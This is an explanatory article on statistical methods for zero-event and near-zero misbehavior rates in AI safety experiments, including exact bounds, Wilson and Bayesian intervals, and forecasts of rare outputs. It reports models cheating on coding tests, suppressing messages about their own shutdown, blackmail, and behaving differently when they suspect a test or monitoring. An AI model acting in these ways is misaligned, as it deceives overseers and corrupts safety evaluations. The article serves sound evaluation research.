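# Zero-event conditions, separation and near-zero rates in experiments on AI misbehavior

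## How misbehavior experiments produce zero counts

Researchers study misbehavior in AI models by placing a model in an artificial situation where it could cheat, deceive or sabotage, repeating the situation many times, and counting how often it does so. They then change something about the situation, for instance by adding a threat to shut the model down, and count again. If the two counts differ by more than chance would explain, the threat probably matters. The usual formulas for this comparison require some misbehavior and some good conduct in every condition, but many conditions in these experiments produce no misbehavior at all. The formulas then give a margin of error of zero or an infinite effect size. Statisticians had this problem long before anyone tested language models, and AI researchers now use several of their solutions.

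### Runs, scores and cells

A scenario gives the model a job and an opportunity to misbehave while doing it. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, used eleven scenarios. In one, the model sorts Slack messages for a chief executive, and one of the messages recommends discontinuing the model. The model misbehaves if it suppresses that message. One attempt by one model at one scenario is called a run, or trial. Researchers repeat the same prompt because models choose their words partly at random, so a model can behave well in one run and misbehave in the next.

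Each run scores 1 if the model misbehaved and 0 if it did not. Often a second language model judges the run using written criteria. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what happens when training rewards misbehavior, the judge counts a run as blackmail only if the model contacts the person and implies that it will leak their personal information unless they comply. A run in which the model considers blackmail but decides against it does not count. If misbehavior leaves a trace in files, software can score the run. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicts the written specification, so that no honest solution passes all five. They counted a run as cheating if the model edited the test file or if its final program passed the contradictory test. With either scoring method,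 a firm refusal and a run in which the model never noticed its opportunity both score 0.

Factors are the features that researchers vary between runs. Järviniemi and colleagues varied twelve, including whether the model's goals conflict with those of the humans around it (goal conflict) and whether those humans plan to replace the model (replacement threat). In a crossed design, researchers test every combination of factor settings, and each combination is a cell with its own counts of runs and misbehaviors. Adding factors quickly increases the number of cells. Ozer and Nti crossed five models with three levels of pressure and the presence or absence of a notice about a human auditor. This made thirty cells, so their 600 runs came to only twenty per cell.

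### A two-by-two example

This table shows an invented experiment with two factors, which are enough to illustrate the difficulties. One model is run 50 times in each of four cells, with goal conflict and replacement threat each on or off.

| Cell | Misbehaviors / runs | Observed rate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 0 / 50 | 0% | 0 | no finite value |
| Goal conflict only | 5 / 50 | 10% | 0.11 | −2.20 |
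| Replacement threat only | 4 / 50 | 8% | 0.09 | −2.44 |
| Both factors | 20 / 50 | 40% | 0.67 | −0.41 |

The true rate, $p$, is the probability that a run in the cell ends in misbehavior, and it is never observed. The observed rate is the number of misbehaviors divided by the number of runs. It is the maximum likelihood estimate of $p$, meaning the value of $p$ under which the observed data are most probable. For example, the probability of five misbehaviors in 50 runs is proportional to $p^5(1-p)^{45}$, which peaks at $p = 0.10$.

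Another 50 runs would probably have given a somewhat different rate. The standard error measures how far this variation typically puts an estimate from the true value. The textbook formula is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $n$ is the number of runs. For the goal-conflict cell, it gives 4.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that is meant to capture the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The simplest method takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 1.7% to 18.3%.

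To compare cells, researchers mostly use odds rather than rates. The odds of misbehavior are $p/(1-p)$, the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. With both factors on, the model misbehaved in 20 runs and behaved in 30, so the odds are 20/30, or 0.67. The log-odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at a rate of 50% and negative below it. Because log-odds have no upper or lower limit, logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, can add up the effects of factors on this scale without ever predicting a rate below 0% or above 100%.

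An odds ratio divides the odds in one cell by the odds in another. When the replacement threat is present, adding goal conflict raises the odds from 4/46 to 20/30, an odds ratio of 7.7. The rate rises only fivefold, from 8% to 40%; the odds ratio and the ratio of rates are close only when both rates are low. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds ratios to differences in percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% seems a much bigger change in behavior than a rise from 50% to 54%. Both are four-point rises, but their odds ratios are about 5.2 and 1.2.

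An interaction is present when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. In logistic regression, the interaction term for the example is the log odds ratio of goal conflict with the threat present, minus the log odds ratio with the threat absent. With the threat, the odds ratio is 7.7 and its logarithm is 2.04. Without the threat, the odds ratio is 5/45 divided by 0/50, which has no finite value, so the interaction has none either. Liu (2026), in *Bias of Odds Ratio Estimate in Fisher's Exact Test*, studies bias in odds ratio estimates and excludes tables with an empty cell, reasoning that they are rare. That is reasonable for Liu's example, a survey of depression in nearly 4,000 young people, but in the experiment above it would mean discarding the baseline.

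### The chance of seeing nothing

Suppose that the true rate in a cell is $p$ and that the runs are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. (Repeated runs of one scenario can break this assumption.) A single run passes without misbehavior with probability $1-p$, two runs with probability $(1-p)^2$, and all $n$ runs with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

| True rate | No event in 50 runs | No event in 200 runs | No event in 1,000 runs |
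|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 61% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 2% | 36% | 1.8% | under 0.001% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 0.004% | under 0.001% |

A model that misbehaves in 1% of runs will, more often than not, show no misbehavior in 50 runs. Even at a rate of 5%, about one in thirteen 50-run experiments will produce a zero count. The difference between 1% and zero matters in practice, since a model with a 1% rate will misbehave about ten thousand times in a million uses.

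With no events in $n$ trials, the likelihood is $(1-p)^n$, which is largest at $p = 0$, so the maximum likelihood estimate is exactly zero. Chang (2026), in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, stresses that this estimate does not prove the true rate is zero. No finite run of non-events can support that claim, though a long enough run can support the claim that the rate is below a small threshold chosen in advance.

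Crossed designs make it even more likely that at least one cell will have a zero count. If all four cells of a two-by-two experiment had a true misbehavior rate of 2%, the probability of seeing no misbehavior in at least one of them after 50 runs each would be about 84%.

In the data of Järviniemi and colleagues, 74 of the 253 pairings of a model with a scenario contain no misbehavior, including one with 3,611 runs of Meta's Llama 4 Scout. In Ozer and Nti's programming tasks, the Anthropic models Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each cheated in 0 of 120 runs.

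These zeros occurred even though researchers worked hard to avoid them. Järviniemi and colleagues report that their first versions "typically saw zero cases" of the behavior they were studying, and they rewrote the scenarios, in some instances about a dozen times, until misbehavior appeared. Ozer and Nti also gave their models written dilemmas with a tempting shortcut, and in a pilot the models chose the shortcut in 2 of 136 answers. This is a floor effect. Rates are so close to zero that samples of the planned size contain few or no events, and the experiment cannot show whether a factor lowers the rate. The researchers then switched to morally ambiguous shortcuts, but models answering as themselves still took only 1 in 700.

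The empty cell is often the baseline, because a baseline is designed to give the model the least reason to misbehave. In one scenario from Järviniemi and colleagues, the model is asked to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and failing to send it counts as misbehavior. Three recent Claude models practically never failed to send it unless the scenario contained a goal conflict. Järviniemi and colleagues offer an innocent explanation for the failures under goal conflict, which is that the models often stopped to ask the user for clarification. The statistical pattern is still the one in the invented table, because the baseline cell, from which the other effects are measured, is empty or nearly empty.

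### Missed or impossible

The $p$ in the formula $(1-p)^n$ can be zero. The model may have a small tendency to misbehave that didn't show up in 50 runs, or misbehavior may have been impossible in that cell, however many runs the researchers did. Statisticians call the first case a sampling zero and the second a structural zero.

Misbehavior can be impossible because the model lacks the ability. Because a model that cannot operate its tools cannot misuse them, *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) paired some of its harmful requests with harmless tasks that need the same tools. The scenario can also make misbehavior impossible. An email assistant that finishes its work before it opens the message with the compromising secret has no material for blackmail, and the judge will correctly score the run as 0. The treatment may also never reach the model. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance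 From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) posted messages from a scripted teammate, but no agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened them. A zero in a cell like that would measure behavior in the untreated condition.

Moriña, Puig and Navarro (2021), in *Analysis of zero inflated dichotomous variables from a Bayesian perspective*, show why we cannot tell from the count alone which kind of zero it is. Let $\omega$ be the probability that a run offers a real chance to misbehave, and let $p$ now stand for the probability of misbehavior given that chance. A run then scores 1 with probability $\omega p$, so the data depend only on that product. In their example, 430 of 1,564 workers (27%) had gone to work while sick. But 946 of the workers had not been ill on any day of the study, so they could not have done this. Among the remaining 618 the share was 70%, which cannot be calculated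 from the 27% without knowing how many workers had been ill.

The same arithmetic applies to a model under test. If every run offers an opportunity to misbehave and the model takes it 1% of the time, there is a 61% probability of seeing no misbehavior in 50 runs. The probability is also 61% if only one run in ten offers an opportunity and the model takes it 10% of the time. A safety team would presumably judge these two models quite differently. Moriña and colleagues separate $\omega$ from $p$ without further variables, but only by assuming beforehand that $\omega$ lies below one half and $p$ above it.

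Logs of which files the model opened, transcripts in which it mentions the opportunity, or runs of another scenario can give better information than the zero count. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the shortcut in 0 of 200 of Ozer and Nti's written dilemmas, then cheated in 103 of 120 programming tasks. The programming results show that the model was able to cheat and that the dilemmas were a poor guide to its conduct as an agent. However, the two settings differ in more than one way, and the model's true rate in the dilemmas may still have been low.

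### The mirror case

A cell in which every run misbehaves causes the same problem as a cell in which none does. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 of its programming tasks, so its observed rate is 100% and its odds, 120/0, have no finite value. The probability that all $n$ runs misbehave is $p^n$, so a model that behaves honestly 1% of the time would still cheat in all 120 runs about 30% of the time. Swapping the labels "misbehaved" and "did not" turns a full cell into an empty one, so any method that handles an empty cell also handles a full one. Rates can also fall just short of 100%. In a scenario of Järviniemi and colleagues where the model reviews transcripts of its own copies gaming their tests, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrongly recommended deployment in 7,107 of 7,118 runs.

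## What zero events in n runs say about the rate

Fifty runs without misbehavior make a high rate implausible, though they don't reveal the model's true rate. A model that misbehaves in 20% of its runs would show no misbehavior in 50 runs only about once in 70,000 experiments. A confidence interval uses this reasoning to put an upper limit on the rate. The textbook interval can't do this when the count is zero, but several others can, and their upper limits for 0 out of 50 range from 3.8% to 7.1%.

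### Why the textbook interval collapses

The textbook confidence interval, called the Wald interval, is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the empty cell of the two-by-two example, the observed rate is 0, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0 \times 1/50} = 0$ and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. This happens because the amount the count would vary between experiments depends on the true rate, but the formula uses the observed rate in its place. If the true rate were exactly zero, the count would not vary, but it would vary if the true rate were 1%.

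The coverage of an interval is the share of repeated experiments in which it contains the true value. If the true rate is 1%, 61% of 50-run experiments have no events. Each of these produces an interval from 0% to 0%, which does not contain 1%, so coverage is about 39% instead of the intended 95%.

The Wald interval can still fail when a few events occur. With one, two or three events in 50 runs, its lower limit is negative. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using this interval for small AI evaluations in *Position*. In results from a real 20-question test of tool use, they found that some intervals had no width and others extended beyond the range from 0% to 100%.

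The bootstrap, which researchers often use when they distrust a formula, also gives an interval of 0% to 0% when all 50 observed results are zeros. It draws 50 results at random from the observed ones, putting each back before the next draw, and recalculates the rate. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the recalculated rates as the interval. With no events in the data, every recalculated rate is 0%, however many resamples it draws.

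### The rule of three

A better approach starts from possible true rates and asks how surprising the data would be under each. The usual convention rejects any rate under which the probability of seeing no events, $(1-p)^n$, is below 5%. The highest rate that survives is the solution of $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which is

$$p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Zero events in 50 runs gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 5.8% on the rate. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one in twenty experiments of 50 runs would have zero events. The bound does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 5.8%. Calculating that probability would require an assumption about how plausible each rate was beforehand.

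Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so the bound is $p_U \approx 3/n$, which is known as the rule of three.

| Runs, all clean | Exact one-sided 95% bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The approximation is always slightly too high, which makes it conservative. Ten times as many runs lower the bound by a factor of about ten, whereas the width of an ordinary confidence interval shrinks only by a factor of about three.

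The rule comes from medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credits it to the statistician James Hanley, who published it with Abby Lippman-Hand in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The 1995 paper recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 and was written for surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds without cardiac monitors. None of the first 100 patients has a cardiac arrest, so the rule puts the upper limit on the risk at 3%, which may or may not be low enough to continue the practice.

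The same calculation applies to the AI experiments described earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 0 of 120 programming tasks, which gives an upper bound of 2.5%. Llama 4 Scout did not misbehave in any of 3,611 runs of one scenario, which gives an upper bound of 0.08%. Both bounds assume independent runs and would usually be higher if the runs were dependent.

### Five other intervals

The one-sided bound is one of several reasonable ways to summarize the same data. The table gives 95% intervals from different methods for zero events in 50 runs. The last column gives the probability of that result if the true rate equaled the upper limit, so a smaller number means a more cautious limit.

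| Method | Interval for 0/50 | Probability of 0/50 at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided exact bound | 0% to 5.8% | 5% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 7.1% | 2.5% |
| Wilson | 0% to 7.1% | 2.5% |
| Uniform prior | 0.05% to 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Jeffreys | 0% to 4.9% | 8.2% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0% to 3.8% | 14.6% |

The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval applies the reasoning of the one-sided bound in both directions. It excludes any rate under which a count at least as low, or at least as high, as the one observed would have a probability below 2.5%. After zero events in 50 runs, the upper limit solves $(1-p)^{50} = 0.025$, which gives 7.1%. The lower limit is 0, because a count of zero is never improbably high, whatever the rate. The 2.5% allowed for the lower limit is therefore unused, and the interval is in effect a one-sided bound with 97.5% confidence.

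A researcher who only wants an upper limit on the rate can use the one-sided bound, as long as they decide this before seeing the count. If they usually report two-sided intervals but switch to the one-sided bound whenever a cell has zero events, their intervals could miss the true rate in up to 7.5% of experiments (5% from zero counts and 2.5% from unusually high counts).

The Wilson interval repairs the Wald interval by calculating the standard error from the rate under test instead of the observed rate. It keeps every $p$ whose distance from the observed rate $\hat p$ is at most $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. When $\hat p = 0$, squaring both sides and rearranging gives

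$$p \le \frac{z^2}{n+z^2} = \frac{3.84}{53.84} = 7.1\%,$$

where $z = 1.96$. The match with Clopper-Pearson is partly luck. For large $n$, the Wilson limit is about $3.84/n$ and the Clopper-Pearson limit is about $3.69/n$, and these constants come from different calculations.

The uniform-prior and Jeffreys intervals are Bayesian. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate is before the experiment, and multiplies it by the likelihood of the data to get a posterior distribution. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. For a single rate, the arithmetic is simple if the prior belongs to the beta family, a set of two-parameter distributions on the range from 0 to 1. A Beta$(a,b)$ prior becomes a Beta$(a+x,\ b+n-x)$ posterior after $x$ events in $n$ runs.

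The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After 0 out of 50, the posterior is Beta(1, 51), and cutting 2.5% from each end leaves 0.05% to 7.0%. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight near 0% and 100%. It comes from a general rule, which gives equivalent results whether the analyst works with rates, odds or log-odds. Its posterior is Beta(0.5, 50.5), and the upper limit falls to 4.9%. (The exact lower limit is 0.001%, but analysts usually set it to zero when the count is zero.)

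These two priors are both meant to express ignorance, and with 20 events in 50 runs they would give almost the same answer. With no events, the choice has much more influence. The mean of the posterior, a common single-number estimate, is 1.9% with the uniform prior and 1.0% with the Jeffreys prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* gives this disagreement as one reason to use informative priors, which include what people already know about the rate. (Priors for the coefficients of a regression raise further questions.)

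The likelihood-ratio interval includes every rate whose likelihood is close enough to the maximum. The cutoff uses a large-sample approximation in which twice the gap in log-likelihood follows a chi-squared distribution, so a 95% interval includes rates for which this quantity is at most 3.84. For zero events in $n$ runs, the maximum likelihood is 1, at $p = 0$, so the condition is $-2n\ln(1-p) \le 3.84$. With 50 runs, the upper limit is 3.8%. This limit is too low because the approximation assumes that the estimate could fall on either side of the true rate in roughly a bell curve, and an estimate of zero is at the edge of the possible range. A model with a true rate of 3.8% would produce zero events in 50 runs about 15% of the time, so 0 out of 50 is poor grounds for ruling out a rate just above that.

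### Simulations with AI evaluations in mind

Two papers have tested these intervals on data that resemble AI evaluations. Both simulate experiments with a known true rate and count how often each interval contains that rate. They mostly discuss the rate of correct answers, but the mathematics is the same for the rate of misbehavior.

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates uniformly at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Coverage of the Wald and bootstrap intervals was well below target in the smaller samples. Even with 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Coverage of the Wilson and uniform-prior Bayesian intervals was close to target at every size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend using either one. Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

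The simulation's design favors the uniform prior, because a 95% credible interval has an average coverage of exactly 95% at any sample size when the true rates come from the distribution used as the prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with true rates from other distributions. The credible intervals were then too wide in small samples, but the problem quickly diminished as the samples grew.

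*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated 2,000 data sets for each combination of twelve fixed true rates, from 2% to 98%, and sample sizes of up to 100. The table gives the results for a single rate, averaged over all combinations, except in the third column, which gives the coverage in the worst combination.

| Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Average width, in percentage points |
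|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18.3 |
| Uniform prior | 94.9% | 81.0% | 20.9 |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 |

Average coverage for the Wald interval rose from 69% with 15 observations to 91% with 100. Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results and treated the full benchmark score as the truth. Wald intervals covered that score 90.6% of the time and Wilson intervals 95.8%. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval and advises strongly against the bootstrap for samples below 100. The Jeffreys interval performed about as well, but Arawjo wanted a non-Bayesian method. The accompanying software package, evalstats, automatically uses the Wilson interval for a single rate and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 observations.

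### Coverage near zero

Neither paper reports separate results for rates near zero, which are the rates most misbehavior experiments deal with. In the main simulation of Bowyer and colleagues, only about one true rate in a hundred is below 1%. Their additional simulations include a distribution centered on 17% and a fixed rate of 95%, which is equivalent to 5% by symmetry, but nothing closer to 0% or 100%. Arawjo's lowest rate is 2%, and the published averages combine it with the other eleven rates.

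The worst cases in Arawjo's table probably still come from true rates near zero. With ten observations and a true rate of 2%, about 82% of samples contain no event, so the Wald interval can cover the true rate at most 18% of the time, close to the reported 16.6%. With one event in ten observations, the lower limit of the uniform-prior interval is 2.3%, which is already above the true rate. That interval can therefore cover the true rate only when a sample has no events, or about 82% of the time, close to the reported 81.0%.

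To find the probability that the interval contains a given true rate, one can calculate the interval for every possible count from 0 to 50 and add up the probabilities of the counts whose intervals contain that rate. This requires no simulation. The table shows the results for three low rates and 50 runs.

| Method | True rate 0.01% | True rate 0.35% | True rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.5% | 16% | 39% |
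| Uniform prior | 0% | 84% | 91% |
| Wilson | 99.5% | 84% | 91% |
| Jeffreys | 99.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 99.5% | 99% | 99% |

The uniform prior's interval has zero coverage at a true rate of 0.01% because its lower limit is 0.05% even when no events occur. A simple fix is to put the whole 5% in the upper tail when the count is zero, which gives an interval from 0% to 5.7%. The Wilson interval's coverage drops to 84% also because of its lower limit, which is slightly above 0.35% after a single event.

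A safety claim is that the rate is no higher than some value, so an error in the upper limit matters more than one in the lower limit. When an experiment has zero events, the Wilson and uniform-prior intervals have sound upper limits. The Jeffreys interval looks best in the table, but its upper limit is less reliable. If the true rate were just above 4.9%, about 8% of experiments would have zero events, and the Jeffreys interval would wrongly exclude the true rate in each of them. The recommendation to use the Wilson interval is therefore reasonable for routine use, but for a condition with zero events the exact bound is just as easy to calculate and its guarantee holds at every true rate.

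### Comparing an empty cell with another

Researchers usually want to know whether a factor changes the rate. In the two-by-two example, the model misbehaved in 5 of 50 runs with goal conflict and in 0 of 50 without it, a difference of 10 percentage points. The Wald method combines the standard errors of the two rates:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{50} + \frac{0 \times 1}{50}} = 4.2 \text{ percentage points.}$$

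The interval for the difference is 1.7 to 18.3 points, the same as the interval for the goal-conflict cell alone. The empty cell adds no uncertainty, as if the baseline rate were known to be zero.

Robert Newcombe proposed a better method in 1998, which builds the interval from the Wilson limits of the two rates. Let $\hat p_1$ be the higher observed rate, with Wilson limits $l_1$ and $u_1$, and let $\hat p_2$ be the lower one, with limits $l_2$ and $u_2$. The limits for the difference are

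$$(\hat p_1 - \hat p_2) - \sqrt{(\hat p_1 - l_1)^2 + (u_2 - \hat p_2)^2}$$

and

$$(\hat p_1 - \hat p_2) + \sqrt{(u_1 - \hat p_1)^2 + (\hat p_2 - l_2)^2}.$$

The lower limit of the difference allows for the possibility that the first rate is lower than it looks and the second is higher. For 5 out of 50, the Wilson limits are 4.3% and 21.4%. For 0 out of 50, they are 0% and 7.1%. The lower limit for the difference is therefore

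$$10 - \sqrt{5.7^2 + 7.1^2} = 0.9 \text{ points,}$$

and the upper limit is 21.4 points. The uncertainty about the empty cell now enters the calculation, and in the lower limit it counts for more than the uncertainty about the other cell.

The choice of interval can change a conclusion. The replacement threat alone produced 4 misbehaviors in 50 runs. Compared with the zero-event baseline, the Wald interval for the difference is 0.5 to 15.5 points, which excludes zero, suggesting a real effect. Newcombe's interval is −0.6 to 18.8 points, which includes zero.

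Bowyer and colleagues consider Newcombe's method harder to implement and recommend a Bayesian calculation for comparing two rates. The analyst gives each rate a uniform prior, draws a few thousand random values from each posterior, and subtracts one set from the other. The same draws give the probability that one rate is higher than the other. In the example, this probability is 98.7% for goal conflict against the baseline and 97.2% for the replacement threat. Arawjo tested Newcombe's method only in a version for paired data, in which two models answer the same questions. Its coverage averaged 97.8% and never fell below 91%.

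### How many runs a target requires

The exact bound also works in reverse. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below a target $p_0$, an experiment without any events needs at least

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_0)} \approx \frac{3}{p_0}$$

runs. This comes to 59 runs for a target of 5%, 299 for 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

These are minimum run counts, and a plan that uses them can easily fail, because a single event in the 299 runs pushes the upper bound above 1%. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the target, the chance of seeing no events in 299 runs is 22%. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance is 74%, so a model this safe would still fail the test about a quarter of the time.

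A plan that allows a few events needs more runs, but a model with a low true rate is more likely to pass. With 473 runs, the experiment can show that the rate is below 1% even if one event occurs, and with 628 runs, even if two occur. A model with a true rate of 0.1% passes the first test 92% of the time and the second 97%.

Researchers must choose the plan in advance. If they start with 299 runs, see one event, and then extend the experiment to 473, they give an unsafe model a second chance to pass, so the combined procedure has a higher error rate than the 5% of each test alone.

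### Using the bound in later calculations

Analysts often use a zero count to estimate something else, such as how many incidents to expect after release. If they enter the observed rate of zero, the forecast is zero incidents, however heavily people use the model. In a medical example from *The First Positive*, a screening test for a disease that affects one person in 250,000 has given no false positives in 13,000 cases. If the false-positive rate is zero, anyone who tests positive has the disease, but if it is 1 in 13,000, the probability that they have it is 4.9%.

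Using the upper bound instead can also mislead, even though it seems cautious. With a false-positive rate of 3 in 13,000, the probability that the patient is ill falls to 1.7%, and a doctor who relied on that figure might dismiss a real case. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns of this problem and recommends carrying the whole posterior distribution through the calculation, so that the final answer reflects every plausible rate and not only the highest.

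Adding several bounds together makes the exaggeration worse, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose a model has 50 clean runs in each of ten scenarios, and a safety team wants an upper limit on the expected number of misbehaviors if the model goes through each scenario once. Adding the ten bounds of 5.8% gives 0.58. But the ten rates are very unlikely to all be at their limits, because the model would then hardly ever produce 500 clean runs. Applying the 5% criterion to all 500 runs together gives a limit of 0.06, almost ten times lower.

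### Other prompts and models that suspect a test

The bound applies to the runs the researchers could have drawn under the conditions they used. If they ran one prompt 50 times, it is a bound on the rate for that prompt. If they drew 50 prompts at random from a larger collection and ran each one once, it is a bound on the average rate over the collection. That average can be below 5.8% even if one prompt in twenty produces misbehavior every time. The bound does not apply to prompts outside the collection.

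*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) shows that a few runs can miss failures. Broadwater gave four models 90 prompts on safety and security topics and compared three responses per prompt with 100. A failure was any harmful, wrongly compliant or incoherent response. For every model, the share of prompts without a failure was lower with 100 responses. This is expected, since three clean responses give an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate. Failure rates also differed greatly between the 18 risk categories, so a clean result in one category can't be assumed to hold in the others. Broadwater suggests that 20 to 50 responses per prompt are often enough for a stable estimate. That may be true for common failures, but 20 clean responses still give an upper bound of 14%.

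More runs cannot help if the model behaves differently because it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The institute also found that models sometimes change their behavior depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press account of the report.

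A model that considers the possibility of a test may not act on it, and may behave well for the same reasons whether or not it is being tested. But suppose that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in 48 of 50 runs. Only the other two runs show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. If both are clean, the upper bound on its rate of misbehavior without suspicion is 78%, compared with the 5.8% that 50 informative clean runs would give. Researchers can look for signs of suspicion in the model's written reasoning and analyze those runs separately. This check may become less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the institute's report, concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

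## Estimating rates too low to observe by counting

By the rule of three, showing that a rate is below $r$ takes about $3/r$ runs with no misbehavior. For a rate of one in a million, that means three million runs, which is impractical if each run is an agent working for minutes or hours. Such rates still matter when a model is widely used. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a failure in one message per million would happen about 2,500 times a day.

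Counting is inefficient partly because it reduces each run to a 0 or a 1. A language model computes probabilities for everything it writes, and several methods use these probabilities to estimate rates far below those that counting can detect.

### Probabilities of unseen outputs

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the five tokens of a sentence have probabilities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.1, the model will write that sentence once in a million attempts on average. A researcher with access to the token probabilities can calculate the sentence's probability by passing it through the model once, without waiting for the model to write it.

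A similar calculation works for a word that could appear anywhere in an output. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) let a model write normally and, at each position until a target word appeared, recorded the probability that it would come next. The sum of these probabilities over a run, averaged over many runs, estimates the rate at which the word appears. Every run contributes a positive number even if the word never comes up. Yang and colleagues measured rates near one in a billion this way, with standard errors of about 1%.

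Misbehavior rarely consists of one specific word or sentence. A model can phrase the same dangerous instructions in thousands of ways, each with its own probability, so the probability of one phrasing is only a lower bound on the rate of the behavior.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses output probabilities to forecast how the worst-case risk grows as a model receives more prompts. It defines a prompt's elicitation probability $p_i$ as the probability that one response to it shows the behavior. Most prompts have tiny elicitation probabilities, but a larger collection will contain riskier prompts. The task is to use a test set of, say, 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 100,000.

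The method first converts each probability to a score,

$$\psi_i = -\ln(-\ln p_i),$$

which rises with $p_i$. It then borrows from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the far tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape called Gumbel, in which the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above $\psi$ falls along a straight line, $a\psi + b$, with $a$ negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting the share equal to $1/n$ gives the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, and reversing the conversion turns it back into a probability:

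$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p(n) = e^{-e^{-\psi(n)}}.$$

Suppose that the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line implies that it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, to 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000. The forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts is therefore $10^{-1.78}$, or about 1.7%, although no prompt in the test set had a probability above 0.01%.

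Jones and colleagues tested this on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. In most of the tests, the behavior was writing one fixed sentence of harmful instructions. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of the behavior among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside the tenfold range must have been wrong by a factor of over 1,000 on average. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also forecast too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

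For behavior that isn't a fixed string, Jones and colleagues estimated each elicitation probability by sampling 100 responses per prompt and counting those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the task was easier because 100 responses can only reveal fairly high probabilities. A prompt with no events has an estimated probability of zero and a score of minus infinity, so a line can't be fitted to it. For substances where fewer than ten prompts had produced an event, they raised the number of responses to 500.

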